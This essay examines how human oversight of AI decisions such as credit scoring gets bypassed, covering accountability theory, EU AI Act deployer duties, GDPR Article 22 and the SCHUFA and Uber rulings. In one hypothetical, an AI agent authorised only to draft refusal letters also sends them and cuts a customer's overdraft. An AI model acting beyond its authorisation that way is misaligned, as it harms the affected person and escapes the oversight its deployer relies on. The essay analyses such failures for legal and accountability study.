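# Bypassed human oversight of AI decisions and the duties of the organisations that deploy the systems

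## What human oversight is for, and when it has been bypassed

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and can disregard, override or stop it. Many laws and company policies let an organisation use AI for serious decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, only if it maintains this oversight. Sometimes the oversight formally exists, but decisions take effect without it.

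Suppose an ordinary bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The system estimates from each loan application how likely the applicant is to repay, and recommends approval or refusal. On a typical day it recommends 500 refusals. Bank policy requires an employee to make every refusal decision, so one employee opens each case and clicks "confirm". If he works eight hours without a break, he has about 58 seconds per case. Each applicant then receives a letter saying that the bank has considered her application and declined it.

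The software company is the provider, which developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, which gives each party its own duties. The employee is the reviewer, whose job is to check the system's outputs, and the applicant is the affected person.

Fifty-eight seconds may be enough to review a hopeless application. Whether it was enough for someone at the bank to oversee her refusal depends on what the bank and others expect from the reviewer. A large part of what they expect is that somebody can account for the decision afterwards.

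### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" often means little more than good behaviour. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it more narrowly so that an observer could check whether it exists in a given case. He described it as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever has the right to demand an account. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum may ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits a private bank.

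Suppose the refused applicant is a self-employed electrician whose income dipped for one year because she was ill. The bank is the actor. The forum might be the electrician when she complains, and later an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Bovens points out that different forums apply different criteria, so the bank may satisfy one and fail another.

The bank must owe her an explanation, so a leaflet about responsible lending that it chose to send doesn't count. The explanation has to cover this refusal, and it has to justify as well as describe. Telling her that her score was too low only describes the refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to give the facts behind the score and say why they are good grounds for refusing her. She or the ombudsman can then ask questions, such as whether anyone noticed that the bad year was a year of illness, and the forum judges the answers. Finally,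 the bank can face consequences, such as a fine, an order to reconsider or bad publicity. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and somebody other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and leaves it to others to act. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later paper, still uses this scheme, dividing the relation into giving reasons, debate and consequences.

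Responsibility, liability and transparency are easily confused with accountability. Responsibility concerns who brought an outcome about or had a duty to prevent it, and a person can be responsible for a refusal that nobody asks him about. Liability is legal exposure to a penalty or a compensation claim, which the bank might settle without giving the electrician any reasons. Transparency means that information is available, but Bovens notes that this does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. The bank could publish its entire scoring formula and still never answer for her case.

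### Three arrangements and their purposes

The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI on the European Commission's website name three ways of organising oversight, which *Human Agency and Oversight* defines: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, though according to the definition this is often neither possible nor desirable. The bank claims to have the common form of this arrangement, approval before each decision. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system while it runs. For example, a risk officer sees that the day's refusals of self-employed people have doubled overnight and suspends the system. Human-in-command means control over the whole activity, including whether and how to use the system. At the bank, the board would have this control and could decide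 that the system may score credit cards but not mortgages.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons a policymaker might want a person involved in a decision, and complain that policymakers rarely specify which they have in mind. Some are modest, such as slowing the process down or preserving somebody's job. The three that matter most for the electrician are correcting errors, respecting the dignity of the person affected, and having someone who answers for the decision.

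Correction covers several kinds of mistake, and the arrangements differ in how well they catch each. A reviewer with the electrician's file open can spot that her income was typed wrongly, or that it is right but misleading because she was ill. He is badly placed to notice that the system marks down self-employed people in general, since that pattern appears across thousands of files and he sees them one at a time. Monitoring is much better at detecting such patterns. The people in command are responsible for stopping a system that nobody should have bought.

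Respect for the person, by contrast, favours individual review, because only that, and not a dashboard, can assure the electrician that a human being considered her situation. For accountability, she may need to know both who refused her loan and who chose to let a machine score applicants. Approval before each decision identifies the first person, and control over use identifies the second.

These purposes can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues stress that some reasons for involving a person have nothing to do with accuracy, and that a careless combination of human and machine can perform worse than either alone, because people slow the machine down and their biases make its decisions less consistent. Reviewers who make a system less accurate may therefore still be worth keeping for other reasons, and improved accuracy would not show that anyone can answer for the results.

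### Four forms of bypass

Oversight bypass occurs when a decision or action takes effect without the human oversight that law or policy requires, or that the organisation says took place. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) supplies the core of this idea by distinguishing whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. In the paper's sense, a human is in the loop only if they have meaningful influence over particular cases, so an employee who merely clicks does not qualify. Bypass involves a human who appears to be in the loop but isn't. An openly mechanical lottery bypasses no oversight, because nobody required or promised a human judge.

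The false appearance of human judgment is itself harmful. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that it deprives people of a meaningful chance to contest the decision and confuses public debate about whether to automate the field at all. The electrician who thinks a loan officer weighed her file will write to plead with the officer instead of asking which data the system used.

Bypass takes four forms, and each breaks Bovens's relation in a different place.

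The simplest way to bypass oversight is for the reviewer to approve an output without checking it, even though he has the file and could read it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, says that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The bank can show who approved the decision and when, but if the electrician asks the reviewer for his reasons, the reviewer can give none beyond the score.

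In other cases, the organisation removes the review or deprives it of what it needs to work. The reviewer may be willing, but management has set the quota of 500, left the income history off his screen, or made it known that it dislikes overrides (decisions to depart from the system's output). The EDPS describes Polish job centres that, between 2014 and 2019, used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices, staff formally had to validate the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume. In such cases the forum questions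 the wrong actor. The reviewer has to explain an outcome that somebody else's quota determined, and the blame tends to stay with him because he is closest to the decision.

A deployer can also describe its use of the system so that the oversight rules seem not to apply. The bank calls its product "decision support" and says the employee decides. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains why this is attractive. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing. On a narrow reading, adding any human exempts a decision from those rules and from the duty to tell people that automation was involved. A breach then becomes practically impossible to detect from outside. Levitina describes what the rules make possible but does not measure how often organisations do it. The effect on accountability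 is still severe, because the forum never gets to ask questions. The electrician doesn't know there is a scoring system to ask about, and the regulator has no complaint to follow up.

Finally, the system may act without approval, or beyond the approval it had. Imagine that the bank replaces its scoring tool with an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions through other software with little step-by-step instruction. The bank authorises the agent only to draft refusal letters, but it also sends them and cuts the electrician's existing overdraft. The forum then finds no human decision to judge at the moment of the action, and will probably be told that the agent acted autonomously. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object that calling the agent autonomous ends the inquiry too early, because people defined its permissions and authorised its deployment.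 On this view, the forum can still judge those earlier choices, but only after the electrician has lost the overdraft.

### Bypass and honest error

Suppose instead that the reviewer spends twenty minutes on the electrician's file. He reads the doctor's letter, phones the electrician, and refuses a loan she would have repaid, because he misjudges how quickly her trade will recover. This hurts her as much as a careless click would have, but it isn't a bypass. He can explain his refusal, she can challenge his reasons, and the ombudsman can find them poor and make the bank reconsider. A reflex click to refuse is still a bypass, even if any careful lender would have refused the application.

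Whether oversight was bypassed therefore depends on whether real review took place. The EDPS has a usable list of what real review requires, taken from Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also defines *effective* oversight, which must have a tangible positive effect on outcomes. That effect should matter to a bank deciding whether review is worth its cost, but it is a poor test of whether review took place, because a careful reviewer of a very good system would change almost nothing and so look ineffective.

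For the same reason, a high rate of agreement with a system proves little by itself. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. According to the EDPS, this may reflect trust in the tool, or it may mean that officers had stopped judging for themselves. There are also cases in between, where a reviewer does look at the file but the score has already influenced how he interprets it.

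### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Long before banks bought scoring systems, philosophers and political theorists worried about decisions that nobody answers for. Two of their diagnoses come up often in the debate on AI.

Thompson (1980) argued that so many government officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. This is the problem of many hands, and the bank has it too. The provider's engineers chose the training data, a risk manager set the cut-off score, an operations manager set the quota, and the reviewer clicked. Each can truthfully say that his own part was small. According to Bovens, a forum can respond in four ways: hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top and work down, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each person by his own contribution. Courts and regulators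 often choose the organisation, which spares them from working out who did what. Bovens thinks individual judgement is the fairer method for sanctions, though it takes far more investigation.

Matthias (2004) makes a more radical claim in *The responsibility gap*, that nobody can justly be blamed for a growing class of machine actions. He argues that people can be responsible only for what they control. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible while it runs as the operating manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. But if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither of them can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be responsible for it.

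He considers the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He dismisses the remedy in a footnote, arguing that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Later he says that supervision is sometimes impossible in principle, as when the machine has more information than its operator or acts too fast, and sometimes "for economic reasons".

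Those two kinds of impossibility deserve different treatment. When no human could supervise a machine, Matthias has a serious point, although *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that even autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap. Economic impossibility usually reflects someone's decision about money, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, gives a reason to hold that person to account. He argues that people who have the knowledge and power to fix a defective organisational structure, and fail to, can be responsible for the harm that follows. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone else in turn.

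A loan refusal letter can wait a day. With ten reviewers instead of one, each file would get nearly ten minutes. The bank may reply that ten salaries would cancel the savings it bought the system for, which is roughly what Matthias predicts in a footnote. That may be true, but the bank chose to act on that reason, and a forum can ask the bank to justify it.

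## What principles and laws require of deployers

A forum that asks the bank to justify its single reviewer needs a standard for judging the answer. International principles and management standards provide one, but the bank does not have to follow them. It will have to comply with the EU's AI Act, although most of the relevant duties start only in December 2027.

### Voluntary principles and standards

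In 2019 the member governments of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, agreed a set of AI principles, which they revised in 2024. Under the accountability principle, "AI actors", which include organisations that deploy or operate AI, should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, to a degree that depends on their role and the context. Since the revision, they should also ensure traceability, so that anyone who later asks about an output can follow the data, processes and decisions behind it. Another principle calls for safeguards such as a capacity for human oversight.

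A bank that followed this could tell the electrician why it refused her. But the principles create no forum in Bovens's sense. The recommendation is not legally binding, even on the governments that adopted it, and it gives the electrician nobody to complain to.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is closer to a list of things to do. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, which concerns the organisation rather than the software, the organisation documents who is responsible for which AI risks, trains those people, defines the roles of staff who work alongside a system, and has its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. At the bank, this would mean that a named executive had approved the plan to have one employee confirm 500 refusals a day. If the quota had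 reduced the review to a formality, the forum could then question that executive as well as the reviewer. However, NIST does not inspect anyone, and a company that uses the framework badly breaks no rule.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, describes a management system for AI that an independent body can certify. The organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, including some on responsible use and on dividing responsibilities with suppliers. The organisation may leave out a control if it can justify the omission. The certificate is evidence that the bank has procedures for overseeing its AI, but not that anyone read the electrician's file, because an auditor may check the procedures without asking how long the reviewer spends on each case.

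Contracts, laws and public commitments can give force to voluntary instruments. A customer can require certification in a contract. A legislature can refer to the instruments in law, as Colorado did in 2024 when it made NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 standards for judging a deployer's risk management. And if a bank publicly says it follows one of them, others can compare that claim with its conduct.

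### What the provider must make possible

The AI Act attaches its main duties to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example. A bank's scoring system remains high-risk even if the bank adds a human reviewer, since under draft Commission guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement has "no effect on the classification".

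The Act divides oversight between the two companies. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, which must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Its fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable a reviewer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that he can detect anomalies. The bank's reviewer would need to know, for example, that the system performs poorly on irregular incomes.
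- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other evidence shows it to be wrong.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A low score might mean that the applicant is likely to default, or only that the system has little data about her.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

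All five are abilities, so the provider has met its obligation if the reviewer could have opened the electrician's file, understood the score and overridden it, even if he did none of these things. Article 14(5) goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, though there is no equivalent rule for loans. The deployer generally may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

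Under Article 14(3), the provider can arrange oversight in two ways. It can build a measure into the product, such as a "confirm" button that stays inactive until the reviewer has opened the income history. It can also identify a measure for the deployer to implement, such as a limit on the number of files per day. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use, which must include the human oversight measures under Article 13(3)(d). A bank should therefore find at least part of what its reviewer is supposed to do in those instructions.

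### What the bank must do

The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page on its help site for the Act, sets out the duties of deployers in twelve paragraphs. The bank has these duties even when the provider runs the software on its own servers. In guidelines on a different part of the Act, discussed in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission says the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, even if they have no technical control over it.

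Paragraph 1 requires the bank to take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the instructions. A circular telling staff to read the instructions would hardly be enough if the bank's own screens made those instructions impossible to follow.

Paragraph 2 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support. The employee with 500 files is competent if he can read a self-employed person's accounts, and trained if somebody has shown him what the score leaves out. He has authority if he can approve a loan against the system's advice without a manager's permission. The paragraph does not mention time, so anyone challenging the 58 seconds under it would have to argue that a reviewer without time lacks "the necessary support". The bank could answer that support means a helpline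 and a supervisor. The first reading seems better, because competence and authority are of no use to someone who has no time to exercise them, but the Act contains no definition that would settle the question.

Paragraph 2 of Article 26 is harder to apply when a reviewer has everything he needs but accepts the score without reading the file. The paragraph governs whom the bank appoints and under what conditions, but does not oblige him to read each file. Nothing in Article 26 forbids a bank to refuse a loan on the score alone. The article is stricter for police who use biometric identification on recorded material, since paragraph 10 prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person if it rests solely on the system's output. For a loan, a duty to check every case has to come from the provider's instructions, the bank's own policy, or other law such as Article 22 of the GDPR.

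Where the bank controls the input data, paragraph 4 also requires it to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the bank supplies only the electrician's income from last year, when she was ill, that income will look normal for her, and the provider cannot correct this however careful it is.

Paragraph 5 sets duties that apply once the system is running, and these fit the "human on the loop". The bank must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. A risk officer might discover, for example, that the system recommends refusing women far more often than men with the same finances. If the bank has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.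 If it identifies a serious incident, it must report it immediately, first to the provider.

Under an exception for financial institutions, a bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the duties to suspend and report appear to remain. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that in Germany the financial supervisor, BaFin, will oversee AI systems used in connection with regulated financial services, while another agency handles most other sectors. The authority that already supervises a German bank will therefore also oversee its AI monitoring.

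Paragraph 11 requires the bank to tell the electrician that it is using a listed high-risk system to make decisions about her or to assist in making them. Because assistance is enough, calling the product "decision support" does not remove the duty. She would at least learn that there is a scoring system to ask about, but not whether anybody had looked beyond the score, because the paragraph does not require the bank to disclose how thorough the human review was. The bank must also keep logs and cooperate with the authorities.

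### Must the bank carry out the provider's measures?

Lawyers can disagree about whether the bank breaks the Act if it appoints a trained reviewer with full authority but ignores the provider's instructions for the review. Suppose the provider instructs the bank to show the reviewer two years of income history, to have him write down a reason before he confirms a refusal, and to give him no more than 60 files a day. The bank does none of this and continues to give him 500 files a day.

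*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) takes a lenient view of deployers' duties. It argues that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to achieve it, but that deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". On this reading, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty only requires deployers to observe passively and suspend use when a risk arises. Their only explicit duty about oversight is then to assign competent people to it.

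A duty to monitor an AI system does not imply a duty to review individual decisions. A risk officer can watch the overall refusal rate without checking any one person's file.

Their argument about instructions is weaker. The passage cites Article 13(1) for the duty to follow them, but that provision concerns how the provider designs the system. The duty is in Article 26(1), which has no exception for oversight. Article 13(3)(d) places the oversight measures inside the instructions, so a bank that ignores the measures is not using the system in accordance with the instructions. Article 26(3) supports this reading because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". There would be little reason to protect that freedom if the bank could decline to implement the measures. Article 14(3)(b)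 also describes the second kind of measure as one for the deployer to implement. Recital 91, an introductory passage that guides interpretation without creating duties, refers to the people whom deployers assign to implement the instructions and human oversight.

Three arguments still support the lenient view. Article 26(3) is a saving clause, which limits other duties and imposes none. The Act defines instructions for use as information from the provider, and "information" describes a table of error rates better than an order about staffing. A court may also hesitate to infer a duty from cross-references when a breach can cost millions. I would expect this last argument to carry some weight with a judge if the inference were long, but it is short. Article 26(1) makes following the instructions compulsory, and the definition of instructions covers the system's "proper use". The bank with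 500 files has most likely broken the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues' own premise, that the duty "does not clearly extend" so far, is also more cautious than their conclusion.

They are still right that the bank's duty can only be as demanding as the manual. If the provider writes only "ensure appropriate human oversight", the bank can maintain that 58 seconds is appropriate. Providers have a commercial reason to write this way, because a bank will prefer a product that needs fewer staff. They also have a reason to demand more checking than any customer will pay for, so that they can point to the manual when something goes wrong. Article 14(3) should restrain both practices, since it requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. But it will help the electrician only if somebody enforces it against the provider.

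Under Article 26(3), the bank still has its other duties under EU and national law, so following the provider's instructions, however good they are, doesn't excuse a breach of data protection or discrimination law.

### Fines and complaints

According to EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the maximum fine for most breaches by providers and deployers, including breaches of Article 26, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million. Supplying misleading information to an authority carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A bank that tells the regulator that a person reviewed every refusal, when nobody did, may face penalties for both the lack of oversight and the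 false statement.

These fines can be compared with what the bank saved by hiring one reviewer instead of ten. Suppose nine more reviewers would cost €450,000 a year. Against a fine of €60 million, hiring them would pay for itself if the yearly chance of being fined exceeded 0.75%. Against a fine of €6 million, the chance would have to exceed 7.5%. Nobody yet knows how often authorities will fine deployers or how much, and national penalties may also include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Still, the calculation shows why a bank might care more about the likelihood of an inspection than about the maximum fine.

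The electrician can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, whereas the OECD principles provide no such forum. She can use it only if she suspects something is wrong and the relevant duties have started to apply.

### What applies today

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the three articles.

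The legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were not ready on time. According to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website, the Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final regulation sets fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore warns companies not to count on another extension if the standards are late again.

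Even after December 2027, the rules will not cover many systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of a high-risk system that was on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market. If a provider sold its credit-scoring system to one bank in 2026, a second bank could apparently buy the same model in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26, as long as the design had stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a welfare office will eventually have to comply where a private bank might not.

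The size of this gap depends on what counts as a significant change, since lenders refit scoring models as the economy and their customers change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the test as whether somebody has substantially modified the system, and recital 177 of the original Act treats the two terms as equivalent. But the Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, the check it must carry out before selling a high-risk system. An older system never had that assessment, so the provider might say that it had always planned to retrain the system yearly, and an authority would have no document to check this claim against.

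The duty on AI literacy already applies. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In July 2026 the Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures to *support the development* of AI literacy, taking into account what staff know and whom the system affects. Companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* concludes that businesses run less risk if an employee turns out to know too little. Legal 500's note for employers, dated November 2026, still describes the earlier duty to ensure adequate literacy.

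The bank previously had to have a reviewer who understood the score. Now it only has to offer him a course, so it could meet its literacy duty even if he still doesn't know what the score means. The stricter requirement will return in December 2027, when Article 26(2) will require the people who carry out oversight to have the necessary competence and training.

### Guidelines and standards still to come

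The Commission could settle some of these arguments in practice. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers among its plans for 2026. Its publications so far cover related questions. Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports on a draft of 19 May 2026 about which systems are high-risk. The Commission published final guidelines on transparency that November. It also sought comments on a draft template for the impact assessment that some deployers must carry out, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. None of these documents settles whether a deployer must implement the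 provider's oversight measures, or how much time "necessary support" includes. Guidelines would not bind a court, but an authority deciding whether to fine the bank would probably follow them.

Harmonised standards, the technical documents companies can use to show that they comply, are also late. Gardhouse and colleagues give the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for those on high-risk systems. A standard on human oversight would mainly help providers, because Article 14 is about design. It would affect the bank through the product and the manual. For instance, every system on the market might come with a recommended maximum caseload, which would be much harder to ignore than a vague sentence about appropriate oversight.

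### Binding duties outside the EU

Other governments have also made human oversight compulsory, but often only for themselves.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, maintain suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, which the agency must report. The memorandum would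 cover a federal agency that screened applicants for government-backed loans, but it doesn't cover the electrician's bank. It also gives her no right to sue, because it is an instruction within the executive branch.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department must first complete an assessment that places its system at one of four levels of impact. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Article 26 has no such rule for loans. The bank could arguably satisfy one without changing its practice, because its employee makes the final decision in the sense that no letter goes out until he clicks. Unless a rule about who makes the final decision also specifies what that person must do first, a department can satisfy it with a nominal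 review. The EU's legislators instead require capable reviewers and a system that those reviewers can overrule, but leave open whether a reviewer must look at every case.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required private companies that deploy high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments and notify consumers. A person who received an adverse decision on a matter such as a loan could appeal, with human review if technically feasible. A reviewer would then look properly at the few refusals that applicants contest, rather than glance at every one. This costs less and lets the reviewer hear the applicant's side, but it does nothing for people who don't appeal. Banks were exempt from most of the Act if their regulator already applied equivalent rules to their AI. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to the end of June 2026, and in 2026 it took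 up a narrower replacement. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to what lawmakers considered reasonable than to deployers' current duties in Colorado.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest foreign counterpart to the EU's law. It classes loan screening as a "high-impact" use. Companies responsible for such systems must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, arrange human supervision and document that they have done so. These duties apply to "AI business operators", which are companies that develop AI or offer products or services using it. The electrician's bank might be an operator because it offers loans with the help of AI, but it could argue that it is merely a customer of the software company. Under the EU's law, the bank is plainly a deployer. The maximum administrative fine in South Korea is small,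 at 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

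## When a person's involvement counts in law

A bank can also try to keep its refusals outside the rules on automated decisions by involving an employee after the system scores an applicant and before the bank sends the letter. Whether this works depends on how each law defines human involvement.

### What the word "solely" is worth

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The accompanying recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on contract or consent,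 it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell them that the decision is automated and give them meaningful information about the logic behind it.

If the bank's software refused the electrician with nobody involved, the bank would need one of those exceptions. Necessity would be hard to show, because data protection authorities interpret it narrowly and loan officers can do the same job. The bank would probably have to ask for her consent, and then provide a person to whom she could explain her illness. If "solely" is read literally, the employee's click counts as involvement, and the bank can avoid these duties by employing somebody who adds nothing to the decision. The rest of the GDPR would still apply, including its rules on accurate data, but the electrician would lose the protections specific to automated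 decisions.

The EU's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading in their 2018 joint guidelines. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a tool from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), starts from both phrases. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring the person who intervenes to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines also expect that person to consider all the relevant data.

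The bank can prove the employee's authority and competence with a job description and a training certificate. But he also has to consider the relevant data afresh for each applicant, and he can't do that in 58 seconds with the electrician's income history missing from his screen. The bank's refusals are therefore probably still automated decisions under the regulators' test. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and two courts have since approached the problem in quite different ways.

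### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

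The CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision by calculating a score if a lender draws strongly on that score. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. For the effect on OQ, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

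The Court wanted to prevent circumvention of Article 22. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be mere preparation, and Article 22 would not apply to it however much it influenced the refusal. OQ would also struggle to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic because it had made no decision, and the lender generally could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

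If the electrician's bank received its scores from an agency like SCHUFA and refused almost everyone with a low score, the agency would have made an automated decision about her before the bank's employee opened her file. The agency would need an exception under Article 22, however carefully the employee then reviewed the file.

The bank in the example bought software and calculates the scores itself, so the answer is less certain. It could argue that the Court was filling a gap that exists only when three parties are involved, and that there is no gap here because the electrician can demand everything from the bank. On this view, a court should look at the refusal and the employee who confirmed it. But the bank would still be calling a decisive score "preparation", which the Court refused to accept from SCHUFA. Extending the judgment to a lender's own scores seems reasonable, although the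 CJEU has not done so in this case. Even if the bank wins that argument, it has to show that its employee's review was meaningful.

A careful bank has more reason to object to the judgment. The Court accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice without examining what the lender's staff did with a low score. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it is also less clear that a score is a decision at all. A high rate of agreement does not show whether anyone thought about the case, as with the Spanish police officers who nearly always followed VioGén. A careful reviewer can refuse an applicant for the same reason the score is low, such as three unpaid loans. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong".

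The ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful. The law firm Michalsons explains that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law authorises such scoring. The court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their calculation.

### What Uber had to show

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the human reviewers themselves. On 4 April 2023 it decided three cases that London drivers, supported by a drivers' union, had brought against the ride companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud.

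Uber argued that its staff were involved in the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes a two-stage process. Software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming fraud. A district court had accepted this defence in 2021. De Clercq, another law firm, reports the defence as a claim that a specialised team investigated each case thoroughly.

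The appeal court did not accept that there had been actual human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that Uber gave no examples of its risk team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently, and no figures for how many times this had happened. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act. The fourth driver lost on this point because it was undisputed that Uber had interviewed him in person before closing his account, so the court found human intervention sufficiently plausible.

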